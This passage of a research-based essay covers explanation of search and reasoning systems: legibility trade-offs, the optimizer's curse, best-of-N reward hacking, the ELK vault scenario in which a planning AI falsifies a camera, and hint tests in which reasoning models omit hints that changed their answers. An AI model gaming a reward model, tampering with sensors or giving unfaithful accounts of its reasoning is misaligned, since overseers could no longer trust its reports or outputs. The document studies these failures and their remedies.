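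But the helpful prover never became as accurate as the model trained only for correct answers. Kirchner and colleagues call this gap a "legibility tax". *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) gives the accuracies as about 60% for the helpful prover and 80% for the other model.

The experiment covered one set of fairly easy problems with known answers, and the method depended on the size of the verifier. A verifier with a ten-thousandth of the prover's computation led to gibberish, and one as large as the prover did not become harder to fool. Kirchner and colleagues also distinguish legible solutions from explanations of the model. A legible solution, like a certificate, lets a reader check the answer even if the model reached it another way.

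### Whether readable solutions must be less accurate

Later research suggests that much of this loss of accuracy came from requiring the same text both to solve the problem and to be easy to check. Kim and Lee trained one model to solve problems and another, a translator, to rewrite its solutions in a form that a small verifier could check. The solver answered 57.0% of test problems correctly, and the translator's versions were correct on 56.9%. A single model trained to do both, roughly as Kirchner and colleagues had done, answered 22.3% correctly.

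These figures come from small, old models, and Kim and Lee acknowledge that their single prover may have done badly partly because it had to write its proof without reasoning first. They also didn't test human readers. More importantly, the translator rewrites a solution after the solver has finished, so the reader gets a proof that is easier to check but loses the main advantage of a chain of thought, which is that the text took part in producing the answer.

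A second approach keeps a single text but checks more of it. In *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning*, Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026) taught language models to analyse chess positions in a fixed format. The model lists candidate moves, gives an estimated win rate and a likely continuation for each, and then names the best. This puts the selection in the text, where a reader can see it. They then continued training in two ways, one rewarding only the correct move and the other also rewarding claims in the analysis that matched the chess engine Stockfish's evaluations.

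| Qwen3-8B model | Correct moves | Average error in win rates | Names the move it rated highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before further training | 21.2% | 31.0 points | 96.1% |
| Rewarded for moves only | 53.4% | 45.2 points | 72.1% |
| Rewarded for moves and claims | 53.6% | 21.8 points | 97.8% |

When rewarded only for its moves, the model played far better, but in more than a quarter of positions it recommended a move other than the one its analysis rated highest. Rewarding the claims in the analysis corrected this without reducing accuracy. Kim and colleagues found the same pattern in school mathematics. But rewarding claims requires a source of truth for each one, and in chess that source was a program that searches. The better-written analysis also doesn't prove that the model chose its move because of the win rates it wrote down.

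The reasoning text that is most useful for training a model can be hard for people to follow. In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025) trained four small models on different kinds of reasoning text and asked 100 people to rate examples of each kind. Long, rambling chains from DeepSeek R1 gave the highest accuracy in three of the four models, but people rated these chains lowest. The chains scored 3.46 out of 5 for "I could follow each step in the reasoning without confusion". Orderly, correct chains written by a program scored 4.84 but produced some of the least accurate models. *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes* (2025) reports the same ratings. Both the accuracy results and the ratings concern text used for training, so they don't show that a model must write confusingly to reason well.

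Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, measured legibility by performance instead of ratings. They gave a weak model the first part of a stronger model's chain of reasoning and recorded whether it could then finish the problem. Across 84,396 chains from 12 openly available models, more accurate models tended to write slightly less helpful chains (correlation −0.39), and the most accurate model ranked second to last for helpfulness. But Kimi-K2-Thinking ranked third for accuracy and first for helpfulness, so a strong model can also write chains that help a weaker one.

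### Rudin's challenge to the trade-off

All these experiments start with a language model and measure what it loses when it is made readable. Cynthia Rudin, in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), questions whether people need an opaque model at all. She calls it a "myth" that a more interpretable model is necessarily less accurate. A well-known diagram from the US defence research agency DARPA shows accuracy falling as models become easier to explain, but Rudin points out that its axes have no units and that it isn't based on data.

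One of Rudin's tests concerns predictions of whether a defendant will be arrested again. American courts use COMPAS, a proprietary system that needs more than 130 pieces of information. On data from Broward County in Florida, a list of three rules had similar rates of correct and false predictions. It predicts an arrest within two years if the person is

- a man aged 18 to 20;
- aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences; or
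- of any age with more than three earlier offences.

Everyone can see that the first rule depends on sex, and a defendant's lawyer can object to it.

A readable model can also become more accurate because people can correct it. Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, using records that went back to the 1890s. On a fixed dataset, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1%. The researchers improved performance much more by reading the models' results, finding errors in the data and starting again.

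Finding a short list of rules can itself take a great deal of search. The program that produced the three rules looks for the list with the lowest value of

share of cases predicted wrongly + λ × number of rules,

where λ is the price of each rule. With λ = 0.01, the program adds a rule only if it reduces errors by at least one percentage point. This is a search-and-filter system whose scorer favours readable candidates. Nobody can follow the search, but a defendant can read the whole result.

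*Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), a survey that Rudin co-wrote, argues that there is no scientific evidence for a general trade-off between accuracy and interpretability, but says that very small models almost always lose some accuracy. The results of recent comparisons on data in tables are broadly consistent with this. These comparisons usually measure the AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one.

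- *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data* (2026) compared six methods on 40 datasets. An interpretable method that adds up a separate contribution from each factor or pair of factors did about as well as two leading opaque ones. More compact models trailed by 0.6 to 1.4 AUC points on average.
- *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) found a clearer cost. An opaque model had an AUC of 0.917, and a readable one 0.900.
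- *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) tested 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets and found that those designed to produce compact models took much longer to train.
- *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) reviews a study of 16 drug-related tasks, in which the loss of accuracy was limited, and another of public policy, which found no direct trade-off.

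Rudin's argument is therefore strong for decisions about credit, bail and probably hiring, where the data are facts that people already have names for. In a search-and-filter system, it supports replacing an opaque scorer with a readable one, but it applies much less to the candidates being scored. A readable scorer could still rank millions of molecules, and none of these tests involved a system that must find a chess move or a proof.

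Language models that reason in words have so far played chess far worse than engines that search, such as Stockfish. *LLM CHESS* (2025) estimated the rating of OpenAI's o3, the strongest language model it tested, at about 758, far below master level. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) gives Stockfish a rating of 3652 and reports that, as of April 2026, no language model was known to have reached competition level by reasoning in words. The ratings come from different scales and newer models may play better, but the gap is too large for either to account for it.

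Researchers have directly measured a trade-off between interpretability and capability in language models themselves. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) describes models trained with most of their internal connections forced to zero. The parts responsible for simple tasks were about 16 times smaller than in ordinary models of similar ability. Removing more connections made the models easier to understand but less capable, while making the models larger improved both. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), such models need much more computation to train, and keeping them interpretable beyond tens of millions of active connections is still difficult.

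### Four designs compared

A designer who wants both good answers and usable explanations can choose among search without words, search with words added, reasoning in words, and reasoning that stays inside the network.

| Design | What people gain | What they lose |
|---|---|---|
| Silent search | Strong results in games and planning, with a record that others can check | Reasons in human terms, unless the scorer or the steps use them |
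| Search with a language layer | The same choices, with answers to questions in plain words | Assurance that the words match the search, unless someone checks them |
| Reasoning in words | Text that helps to produce the answer and that a reader can dispute line by line | Strength in tasks such as chess, and an account of why one chain beat another |
| Reasoning in internal states | Long calculations without the need to write each step | Both the text and the search record |

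The language layer is the easiest to add because it does not change the search. The tools that answer questions about an MCTS planner work this way, as does Kim and Lee's translator. A wrong sentence in the layer does not make the decision worse, but for the same reason the error may go unnoticed.

Reasoning in internal states is the hardest to inspect. Networks that choose a chess move directly already do this on a small scale. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* notes that one from DeepMind reached a rating of 2895 in fast online games without search or words. Researchers are developing language models that pass their internal numbers back through the network instead of writing a word and reading it. Such a model could do the long calculations that now have to pass through the text, so the argument that a transformer must write down its hardest reasoning would no longer apply.

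Korbak and colleagues therefore ask developers to consider, before adopting such a design, what people could no longer monitor, and to publish their reasoning if they release the model. They do not ask developers to preserve the chain of thought in every case, because training that changes how a model reasons might make it safer even if the chain of thought became somewhat less informative.

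## Whether picking the best of very many candidates makes a score less reliable

Systems that reason in words and systems that search without them often both finish by returning the candidate with the highest score. That score may be a good guide to ordinary candidates but too high for the winner. The size of the search is therefore a reason to doubt the winning score, even though "it scored best out of a million" sounds like strong support for the choice.

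### The optimizer's curse

Suppose each score is a candidate's true value plus an error, and the errors average zero. Between two equally good candidates, the one with the more favourable error scores higher, so the winner's score tends to be too high. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect the optimizer's curse.

The effect is easiest to calculate when all the candidates are equally good, because the one with the largest error then wins. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the chance that all N of them are below t is Φ(t)ᴺ, where Φ(t) is the chance that a single error is below t. The largest error therefore averages 0.85 standard deviations for three candidates, 3.2 for a thousand and 4.9 for a million.

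A candidate that is clearly better than the rest needs less luck to win. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) gives figures for three candidates. The expected disappointment, which is the expected gap between the winner's score and its true value, falls from 0.85 standard deviations when the candidates are equal to 0.54 when their true values are one standard deviation apart, and to 0.07 when they are three apart. The original paper understated the middle figure as 0.22 because of a mistake in the simulation.

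### Shrinking scores towards the mean

The usual correction moves each score towards the average, and moves it further if the scores are noisy. If true values have mean m and variance τ², and errors have variance σ², the best estimate of a candidate's true value is

m + (s − m) × τ² / (τ² + σ²).

Suppose the retailer's staff estimated costs and drives from maps, so the warehouse scores contain errors. The true values of the 90,000 sites average 35 points with a standard deviation of 4, and the errors have a standard deviation of 3. The scores then have a standard deviation of 5, and the best of 90,000 should score about 57, as site A did. The correction multiplies A's 22-point lead over the average by 16/25, so the board should expect A's true value to be about 35 + 0.64 × 22 = 49.1 points.

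The same correction lowers site B's score from 56.5 to 48.8. A is still ahead, but with errors this large, the chance that it is really better than B is only about 54%. An explanation that reported A's half-point lead but not the size of the errors would be accurate, but it would give the board too much confidence in the choice.

When every score is equally noisy, shrinking changes the estimates but not their order. The order can change if some scores are more reliable than others. Suppose a surveyor has visited site B and reduced the standard deviation of the error in its score to 1. B's score then shrinks only to 55.2, above A's 49.1, so the retailer should buy B.

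A larger search can still lead to a better choice. Under the same assumptions, the best-scoring site out of 1,000 has an expected true value of 45.4, and the best out of a million has one of 50.6. But the score becomes a less reliable forecast, because it overstates the true value by about 9 points instead of about 6. How much this matters depends on what people use the score for. *Valuing Winners* (2026), a study of selection in randomised experiments, argues that the best correction depends on the decision-maker's aim, because identifying the best option is a different problem from estimating how good the chosen one is. The retailer's planners mainly need to identify the best site, while a board that has to approve a price needs to estimate how good the chosen site is.

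Someone also has to supply the average and spread that the correction uses. Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues worked on this problem at Meta, where the same online experiments both select a change and measure its effect. In *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2025), they warn that such corrections are sensitive to the assumed distribution of true effects. In 10,000 simulated experiments in the paper's 2026 version, shrinkage removed the bias on average, but the simulation used the correct distribution. The retailer could get a rough distribution by surveying a random sample of sites. The 90,000 scores alone can't provide it, because they don't show how much of their spread is error.

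### Rare successes and an imperfect filter

A filter can mislead people in a similar way when good candidates are rare. Suppose a chemist searches a billion molecules, and one in a million would work as a drug. The chemist's filter keeps 90% of the good molecules and only 0.1% of the bad ones.

| | Before the filter | After the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Good molecules | 1,000 | 900 |
| Bad molecules | 999,999,000 | About 1,000,000 |
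| Share that are good | 1 in 1,000,000 | About 1 in 1,100 |

A molecule that passes the filter is about 900 times as likely to be good as one picked at random, but a chemist who tested 100 randomly chosen molecules that passed would probably find no good ones. The explanation "It passed a filter that rejects 99.9% of bad molecules" is therefore true, but most people would misread it unless they also knew how rare good molecules are.

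The size of the search does not cause this problem by itself. With a million molecules instead of a billion, the filter would leave about one good molecule among 1,000 bad ones, the same proportion. A larger search makes the proportion worse only if the added candidates are poorer on average.

A second filter of the same quality would leave 810 good molecules and about 1,000 bad ones, and a third would leave 729 good ones and about one bad one. This works only if the filters make different mistakes. An exact check, such as multiplying two proposed factors to see if they give the original number, lets no wrong answers through and so avoids the problem.

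### Artefacts in drug screening

Real drug screens now work on this scale. A docking program tries a virtual molecule in many positions in a model of a protein and scores how well it fits. Chemists then make some of the best-scoring molecules and test them. *Modeling the expansion of virtual screening libraries* (Lyu, Irwin and Shoichet, 2023) reports that the supply of readily available molecules had grown from 3.5 million to more than 29 billion since 2016.

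They docked between 344 million and 1.7 billion molecules against each of three proteins, then drew random subsets of different sizes to see how the top scores changed. The scores of the best 5,000 molecules improved steadily as the subsets grew, and the very highest scores improved fastest. But when the researchers examined the molecules, they found that many had scored well only because of errors in how the program represented them. Some had strained shapes, some had the wrong electric charges, and some had misplaced hydrogen atoms. In the screen of 1.3 billion molecules against one protein, misplaced hydrogen atoms affected more than 98 of the top 100.

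Lyu and colleagues explain the pattern with a simple calculation. Suppose such an error lifts 0.001% of molecules to the top of the list. A library of a million contains ten of these molecules, which take up 10% of the places if chemists test the top 100. A library of a billion contains 10,000, which fill all 100 places. The error is equally common in both libraries, but the chemists still test only 100 molecules.

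These artefacts had almost disappeared below the top 100,000 molecules, whereas the ordinary errors that shrinkage corrects occur throughout the list. Lyu and colleagues therefore suggest testing molecules from several ranges of the ranking, with 20 from the top 100, 20 from the next 900 and so on down to the millionth. In their simulations of large libraries, this reduced the share of artefacts among the tested molecules from 100% to between 25% and 50%. They also suggest rescoring the best molecules with a program that has different flaws.

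Laboratory tests show that larger libraries can still produce better results. *The impact of library size and scale of testing on virtual screening* (2025) compared two screens against AmpC β-lactamase, an enzyme that helps bacteria resist antibiotics. Chemists tested 44 molecules from a screen of 99 million and 1,521 from a screen of 1.7 billion. The larger screen had twice the hit rate, the share of tested molecules that worked, and its hits were more potent. But the study found that hit rates became stable only after several hundred tests, so the rate from 44 molecules is a weak basis for comparison.

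*Chemical Distance-Based Acceleration of Large Library Docking with ChemSTEP* (Mailhot, Holland and colleagues, 2026) extended the comparison to 13.2 billion molecules. The reported hit rates for the three libraries, from smallest to largest, were 2%, 25% and 37%. The rise from 2% to 25% is much larger than the twofold improvement reported in 2025, presumably because the two papers used different standards for a hit. A rate of 2% among 44 molecules would mean a single hit, so the smallest screen can establish little.

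A fairer comparison used 187 tested molecules from each of the two larger screens. Of these, 27 from the library of 13.2 billion were inhibitors above a set strength, compared with 11 from the library of 1.7 billion. The best inhibitor from the larger library was also almost four times as potent as the best from the smaller one. A study of a different protein, *Library docking for Cannabinoid-2 Receptor ligands*, also found stronger molecules in a library of 2.6 billion than in one of 7 million, although chemists tested only 34 molecules from the smaller library.

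These results are compatible with the finding about artefacts, because the chemists did not simply take the highest scores. In the AmpC screens, they considered only negatively charged molecules, which the enzyme is known to bind, and inspected candidates by eye. Most of the few other molecules near the top of the 1.7 billion list scored well because of flaws in the scorer. Mailhot and colleagues report that, in their experience, artefacts begin to appear among the best one in a million molecules, while hit rates are highest at around the best one in 100,000. In a library of 13.2 billion, the best one in a million is 13,200 molecules, so a chemist who tested only the top 100 would be testing only molecules from the range where artefacts occur.

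The evidence therefore supports searching larger libraries if people add checks that don't depend on the score, but not trusting the best score more because the library was larger. For a chemist, a useful explanation of a top-ranked molecule would include the shape, charges and hydrogen positions the program assumed, since these are what it gets wrong when a high rank is an artefact.

### Best-of-N sampling

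Language models make the same problem easier to study, because researchers can generate thousands of answers to a question and compare them with a known solution. Best-of-N sampling returns the highest-scoring of N answers, as in the parcel example. The scorer is often a reward model, a network trained to predict which answers people would prefer.

The effect of this selection on the output has a simple formula. Rank all the answers the model might write by score, from u = 0 for the worst to u = 1 for the best. A single random answer is equally likely to fall anywhere in this range, but the best of N has the density N × uᴺ⁻¹, which piles up near 1. A standard measure of how far one distribution has moved from another, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of the logarithm of this density:

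log N − (N − 1)/N.

With natural logarithms and no tied scores, this is 0.64 for 4 answers, 3.2 for 64 and 5.9 for 1,000. It grows slowly, but even a modest search depends heavily on the highest scores. With 64 answers, about half of the winners come from the top 1%. A reward model could match people's judgments on 99% of answers and still be wrong about most of the answers it selects.

In 2022, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton studied this effect, which they called overoptimisation. They treated one reward model as the truth, trained other reward models to imitate its preferences, and used these proxies to select answers. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) used the same design in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, with 12,600 answers to each question. In some of their runs, the true score rose at first and then fell as the number of candidates (N)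 increased, while the proxy's score kept rising. They call the turning point the hacking threshold.

### When more samples hurt

Whether true quality falls depends on how very large errors are distributed. Suppose a good answer has a true value of 1, a bad answer has a true value of 0, and the scorer adds a random error. We can then calculate how many times more likely a good answer is than a bad one to receive a given score.

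| Distribution of errors | Score of 5 | Score of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Normal, where large errors are very rare | 90 times | About 13,000 times |
| Laplace, where large errors are less rare | 2.7 times | 2.7 times |
| Cauchy, where huge errors are fairly common | 1.5 times | 1.2 times |

With normally distributed errors, a higher score is always stronger evidence of a good answer. With Laplace errors, raising the score beyond a certain point adds no further evidence. With Cauchy errors, an extreme score almost certainly comes from a huge error, and a bad answer is nearly as likely to have such an error as a good one.

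*Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version of this result. As the number of answers grows, the average quality of the top-scoring answer approaches the best possible if the scorer's errors are normally distributed, levels off if they follow a Laplace distribution, and returns to that of a random answer if they have heavy tails like those of the Cauchy distribution. Even with normal errors, the top-scoring answer can be worse than a random one if the scorer is noisiest on bad answers, because those answers then get the highest scores.

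Few such failures appeared in tests of real reward models. The tests covered 65 combinations of task and reward model, with 32 answers to each question, and all the failures were in writing code. In a separate test with 256 answers to each mathematics problem, none of four reward models showed a clear fall in accuracy when given both the question and the answer. One did when given only the answer, with its accuracy peaking at 4 answers per problem and dropping by 6 percentage points at 256.

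Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, found much larger falls when they used a reward model from 2023 to choose among up to 512 answers from a small language model. They also tested a penalty for unusual answers. They trained a second network on typical answers to predict some of the reward model's internal numbers, and treated a large prediction error as a sign that an answer was unusual. They then subtracted a multiple of this error from the reward to get a new score.

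| Test | Reward model: best accuracy at any N | Reward model: 512 samples | Reward model and penalty: 512 samples | Penalty alone: 512 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 79.3% | 71.5% | 81.1% | 80.3% |
| MATH-500 (harder mathematics) | 11.5% | 8.5% | 10.1% | 11.9% |
| BBH-Hard (mixed reasoning) | 17.3% | 1.7% | 11.0% | 22.1% |

The penalty reduced the damage on all three tests. But on two of them, the system did best when it ignored the reward model and picked the most typical answer. This suggests that the reward model was a poor judge of those tasks, so the size of the falls may not be representative of better scorers. The results of Gui and colleagues may be too reassuring, because a pool of 32 answers can't reveal a fall that starts at 100. They point out that no finite pool can rule out a fall at larger sizes.

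### Choosing when to stop

If quality rises and then falls as the number of candidates (N) grows, the simplest remedy is to stop near the peak. Khalaf and colleagues developed HedgeTune, a method that uses a sample of answers with both proxy and true scores to find the N at which another answer would no longer improve the expected true score. It can also tune a softer selection rule, which picks answers at random but favours those with higher scores.

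Khalaf and colleagues argue that the true quality of the chosen answer can have at most one peak or trough as N, the number of candidates, changes. Gui and colleagues give a more cautious rule. They plot the average true quality of answers at each score rank, and prove that as N grows, the true quality of the chosen answer changes direction at most as many times as this curve does. If the curve has several turns, the first peak may not be the highest, so a system that stops there may stop too soon. Their procedure uses half of the test data to check for problems among the top-ranked answers and set a limit on N, then uses the other half to confirm that the limit helps.

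Both methods need some answers whose true quality is known. A company can check answers in mathematics or code, but an employer can't find out how well the applicants it rejected would have done the job. Stopping rules that lack such data solve a different problem. *BEACON* (2025), for example, saves computation by generating another answer only if the expected gain in score is large enough to justify it. It treats the reward model's score as the true value, so it can't detect when a higher score no longer means a better answer.

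Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, designed a selection method that provably doesn't get worse as N, the number of candidates, grows. It limits how far the selected answers can move from what the model would normally write. Yu and colleagues object that this is too conservative in practice, because it also restricts unusual answers that really are better. Huang and colleagues also proved that errors in the reward model limit how good any selection method can be, however much computation it uses. Choosing a better point to stop adding candidates can prevent a loss, but only a better scorer or an independent check can raise that limit.

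### A plan that interferes with the camera

In all these cases, the scorer's errors exist before the search begins, and the search finds them. A harder problem arises when a candidate can cause the error. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) illustrate this in *Eliciting latent knowledge* with an imaginary vault that protects a diamond. An AI system controls the vault's machinery and searches over long sequences of actions. For each sequence, a learned model predicts what the vault's camera will show. A scorer trained on human judgements rates the predicted video, and the system carries out the sequence with the best rating.

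Some plans stop a thief from taking the diamond, while others let the thief take it but leave the camera showing a picture of it. The predicted videos may be identical, so both kinds of plan get the same score. Shrinking the scores or limiting the number of plans wouldn't distinguish between them, although a shorter search would be less likely to find the second kind at all. Showing people the video wouldn't help either, because the second kind of plan falsifies it.

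Explanations based on the search record and the scorer also fail here. The record would correctly list the actions, the predicted video and the rating, and a contrastive explanation would correctly report that the chosen plan beat another because the diamond stayed in view. But people need to know whether it would stay in view because it is still there or because the camera no longer shows the room. Christiano and colleagues argue that the prediction model must have represented this difference in some form to predict the video correctly, but the difference isn't part of the output that people judge.

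"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" considers training a "reporter", an addition to the model that answers questions such as whether the diamond is still on its pedestal. People would train it on simple cases where they know the answer, and hope that it also answers correctly in cases they can't follow. But a reporter that translates what the model has represented about the room would do no better in training than one that works out what a person watching the video would believe. The two differ only when the video would deceive a person, which is when the answer matters most. If the people who label the training cases ever make mistakes, training will favour the second kind, because it reproduces those mistakes.

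Christiano and colleagues consider it sensible to install more cameras and other sensors, but they expect that a sufficiently capable search could find plans that falsify all the sensors' readings together. *some hacky elk ideas*, a response on the AI Alignment Forum, proposes keeping some sensor data out of the system's reach and using it as a check. For instance, the vault's owner might hide a scale under the pedestal. This works best when the hidden data is of a different kind, so that a plan that falsifies the camera's footage does not also falsify the scale's reading. The check would be weaker if the model could infer from other evidence that the scale exists.

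People could also refuse to use plans they can't understand. Christiano and colleagues accept that this would avoid the danger, but worry that such plans may work so well that someone will use them anyway. They base their argument on a worst-case thought experiment and don't estimate how often a real search would find such a plan.

The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* later proposed a method that would not need an honest reporter. Researchers would first use cases without tampering to find the normal reason the diamond appears in the predicted videos. For each new plan, they would then test whether the diamond appears for the same reason. If it doesn't, people can reject the plan without learning how any tampering works. It is hard to decide what counts as the same reason. If the test is too strict, it will also reject a lock that protects the diamond in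 an unfamiliar way, and finding such solutions is one of the main purposes of a large search.

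## Whether explanations in words report what the system did

The owner of the vault could ask the system whether the diamond is still there, and a language model would reply in clear sentences that might be false. Researchers can catch false sentences most easily when the model describes a search that another program ran, because they can compare the description with the search record.

### Language models that describe another program's search

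An and colleagues added a language model to their temporal-logic explainer for shared rides so that dispatchers could type questions in their own words. The model sorts each question about a decision into one of 26 types and translates it into variables and a logic statement. Ordinary code then evaluates the statement against the search tree, and the model writes up the result.

The code collects evidence at three levels. Base-level evidence, such as the number of passengers in a vehicle, comes from a single position in the tree. Derived evidence combines values from many positions, such as the average delay over all the futures in which that vehicle takes the trip. Logic comparison evidence comes from testing formulas on two branches, which the explainer needs when a dispatcher asks why one vehicle got the trip and not another.

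An and colleagues wrote 620 questions and a correct answer to each, then asked the system every question three times. They scored the replies with FactCC, a model trained to classify whether one text is factually consistent with another.

| System | Consistent on the first try | Consistent within three tries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 42.3% | 51.2% |
| GPT-4 with the logic layer | 72.1% | 81.4% |
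| Llama 3.1 alone | 25.8% | 34.6% |
| Llama 3.1 with the logic layer | 67.9% | 83.3% |

The GPT rows are for two different models, so only the Llama rows compare the same model with and without the logic layer. With the layer, Llama 3.1 did about as well as GPT-4, which suggests that accuracy depended more on the calculations than on which model wrote the text. But An and colleagues do not report what data the models had without the layer. If they did not have the search tree, they had to guess, and the comparison shows the value of the data rather than of the logic.

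Even with the logic layer, more than a quarter of GPT-4's first replies failed, and a dispatcher who reads one reply can't tell whether it failed. Some errors may also start before the code runs. If the model mistakes a question about early arrivals for one about late arrivals, the code will give a correct answer about late arrivals.

### A risk of 34.1% or 78.4%

Lu and colleagues dropped the logic layer and had a language model, Llama 3.3, explain the search tree directly. They tested this on FrozenLake, a small game in which a player crosses slippery ice to reach a goal without falling into a hole. They wrote 21 questions and matched each with a saved search tree. The model misidentified the move being asked about in six of them. Fifteen of the final explanations passed all the checks.

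Lu and colleagues print in full one explanation of why the program chose to move left. It begins with the averages from the search, which were −0.733 for left, −0.761 for right and −0.789 for down. Left did have the best average. According to the next paragraph, the program rejected down because of its high risk, 34.1%, but the data listed below that paragraph put the risk at 78.4% for down, 58.4% for left and 60.0% for right. The explanation then concludes that left had a relatively low risk. If 34.1% is correct, this conclusion is wrong, because down was the safest of the three moves.

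Under the rules of the game, 78.4% seems to be the correct figure. On the standard 16-square map, the player's square in this example has a hole on its left and another on its right. Each move goes in the intended direction a third of the time and slips to each side a third of the time. Trying to move down therefore ends in a hole two times out of three, so the risk can't be 34.1%. Trying to move left ends in a hole only one time out of three.

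That is also the explanation most people would want, because moving straight towards a hole looks like a mistake. The generated text mentions slippery ice but not where the holes are, and it leaves out the fourth possible move, up. Lu and colleagues point out the missing move and the long-winded style, but not the contradiction between the two risks.

Their checks could not have caught it, because they used keywords to see whether an explanation mentioned the chosen move, the move in the question and the risk. An explanation can pass with either figure, or with both. Lu and colleagues present the checks as an initial test of whether key evidence appears in the text, and they plan studies with users.

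A short program could compare every figure in an explanation with the saved tree and flag any that don't match. Causal claims are harder to check. MCTS compares averages and visit counts, so saying a move was "rejected because of its risk" is an inference, even when the stated risk is correct. The inference is reasonable here because falling into holes lowers a move's average, but matching the figures would not confirm it.

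### Planting a hint

When a language model explains its own answer, there is no separate search record for comparison. Researchers get around this by planting a possible cause and looking for it in the model's chain of thought. Richard Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, describes the usual procedure:

1. The model answers a multiple-choice question.
2. It answers the question again with a hint that points to a wrong option, such as a remark that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C.
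3. If the model switches to C, the researchers count the hint as having influenced it.
4. They then check whether the chain of thought acknowledges the hint.

A chain that argues for C on other grounds leaves out something that changed the answer. In 2025 Chen and colleagues at Anthropic ran this test with six kinds of hint. Young reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that influenced it 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39%. The chains that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so length and detail don't show that a chain is faithful.

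These low figures came from models trained to reason at length, which appear to do better than others. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) found that three such models described the cues that influenced them much more reliably than any of the ordinary models it tested.

Young repeated the Anthropic test on 12 openly available reasoning models with 498 questions. The hints changed 10,276 answers, and the models acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of those cases. Rates for individual models ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% and depended more on the model's family and training than on its size.

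Young judged the chains in two ways. In the first, Claude Sonnet 4 classified each chain by whether its reasoning depended on the hint. The second method searched for phrases linked to the hint, accepted any match, and passed the remaining chains to a panel of three language models.

| What the hint claimed | Acknowledged, by Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, by phrase search and panel |
|---|---|---|
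| The model gave this answer before | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A professor believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| The question's metadata lists this answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The grading system expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone took this answer from the key without permission | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The choice of judge nearly doubled the rate for the professor hint. A chain of thought might mention the professor's opinion and then present the answer as independent reasoning. The phrase search would count this as faithful, but a judge looking for dependence on the hint might not. The wording of the hints matters too. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in this study, almost twice its score in Anthropic's, and Young notes that the new hints were more explicit. So a single percentage can't describe how faithful a model is in general.

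Some answers may also have changed for reasons unrelated to the hint. Young's sixth hint contained no words and only moved the wrong option to first place. Models switched to that option in 186 of 5,976 runs, which gives a rough upper limit on how often they would do so by chance. A similar number of chance switches could make up less than a tenth of the 2,034 changed answers for the professor hint, but more than a quarter of the 650 for the hint about an earlier answer. The 35.5% figure may therefore be too low.

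What a person learns also depends on whether they read the chain of thought or only the final answer. In a keyword count, Young found an acknowledgement in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the final answers. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), which uses the same questions and models, found that the two texts diverged in 55.4% of cases. The rate was 92.5% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, the model with the highest faithfulness score in Young's main test.

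Young also cites an experiment by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 solved 445 logic puzzles. The model acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time and helpful ones less than 2% of the time. If other models behave like this, tests with wrong hints will overstate how complete the models' explanations are when the answer is right.

### Whether leaving out a hint makes an explanation false

Zaman and Srivastava (*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, 2025) object that the hint test treats an incomplete explanation as a false one. A transformer's calculations are spread over many layers and numbers, and no short text could include them all. A chain of thought may leave out the hint and still correctly report other steps that led to the answer.

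They first ran the hint test on three small models, and at least 80% of the chains failed it. They then tested whether the text of the failed chains had affected the model's answer at all. In one test, they replaced the whole chain with three dots. If the answer changed, the chain must have contributed to the original answer. The answer changed in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in up to 60% for one model. In another test, they altered the model to make it "unlearn" single steps of its reasoning. For the smallest Llama model, at least half of the chains they could test had a step whose removal changed the answer.

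Zaman and Srivastava also sampled more chains for each question. If a model leaves out the hint only to keep the text short, some of its other chains should include it. With the professor hint, the chance that at least one of 16 chains mentioned it rose to nearly 90% for one model but stayed below 50% for the other two. Extra chains made little difference when the hint was in the metadata or was a set of black squares next to the suggested option. These results support the brevity explanation for some hints and models but not for others.

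These results show that a chain can fail the hint test and still be meaningful, but such a chain isn't a good explanation for someone who needs to know what decided the answer. Similarly, if a doctor recommends a drug because of a payment from its maker, an accurate list of the drug's benefits doesn't tell the patient why the doctor recommended it. A second chain that mentions the hint doesn't help a user who sees only the first.

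Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* that a chain of thought is neither necessary nor sufficient for trustworthy interpretability, and that developers who offer one as an explanation should test its faithfulness and publish the findings. They still recommend using chains of thought for communication and monitoring. Their position fits both sets of results.

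Readers can also find it hard to tell from the text whether part of a chain of reasoning affects the answer. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) compares how important individual steps appear with how important they are. It cites evidence that models often keep writing reasoning long after the answer is settled. A reader would naturally take those later steps as reasons for the answer, although the model would have given the same answer without them.

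### Less reasoning on the page

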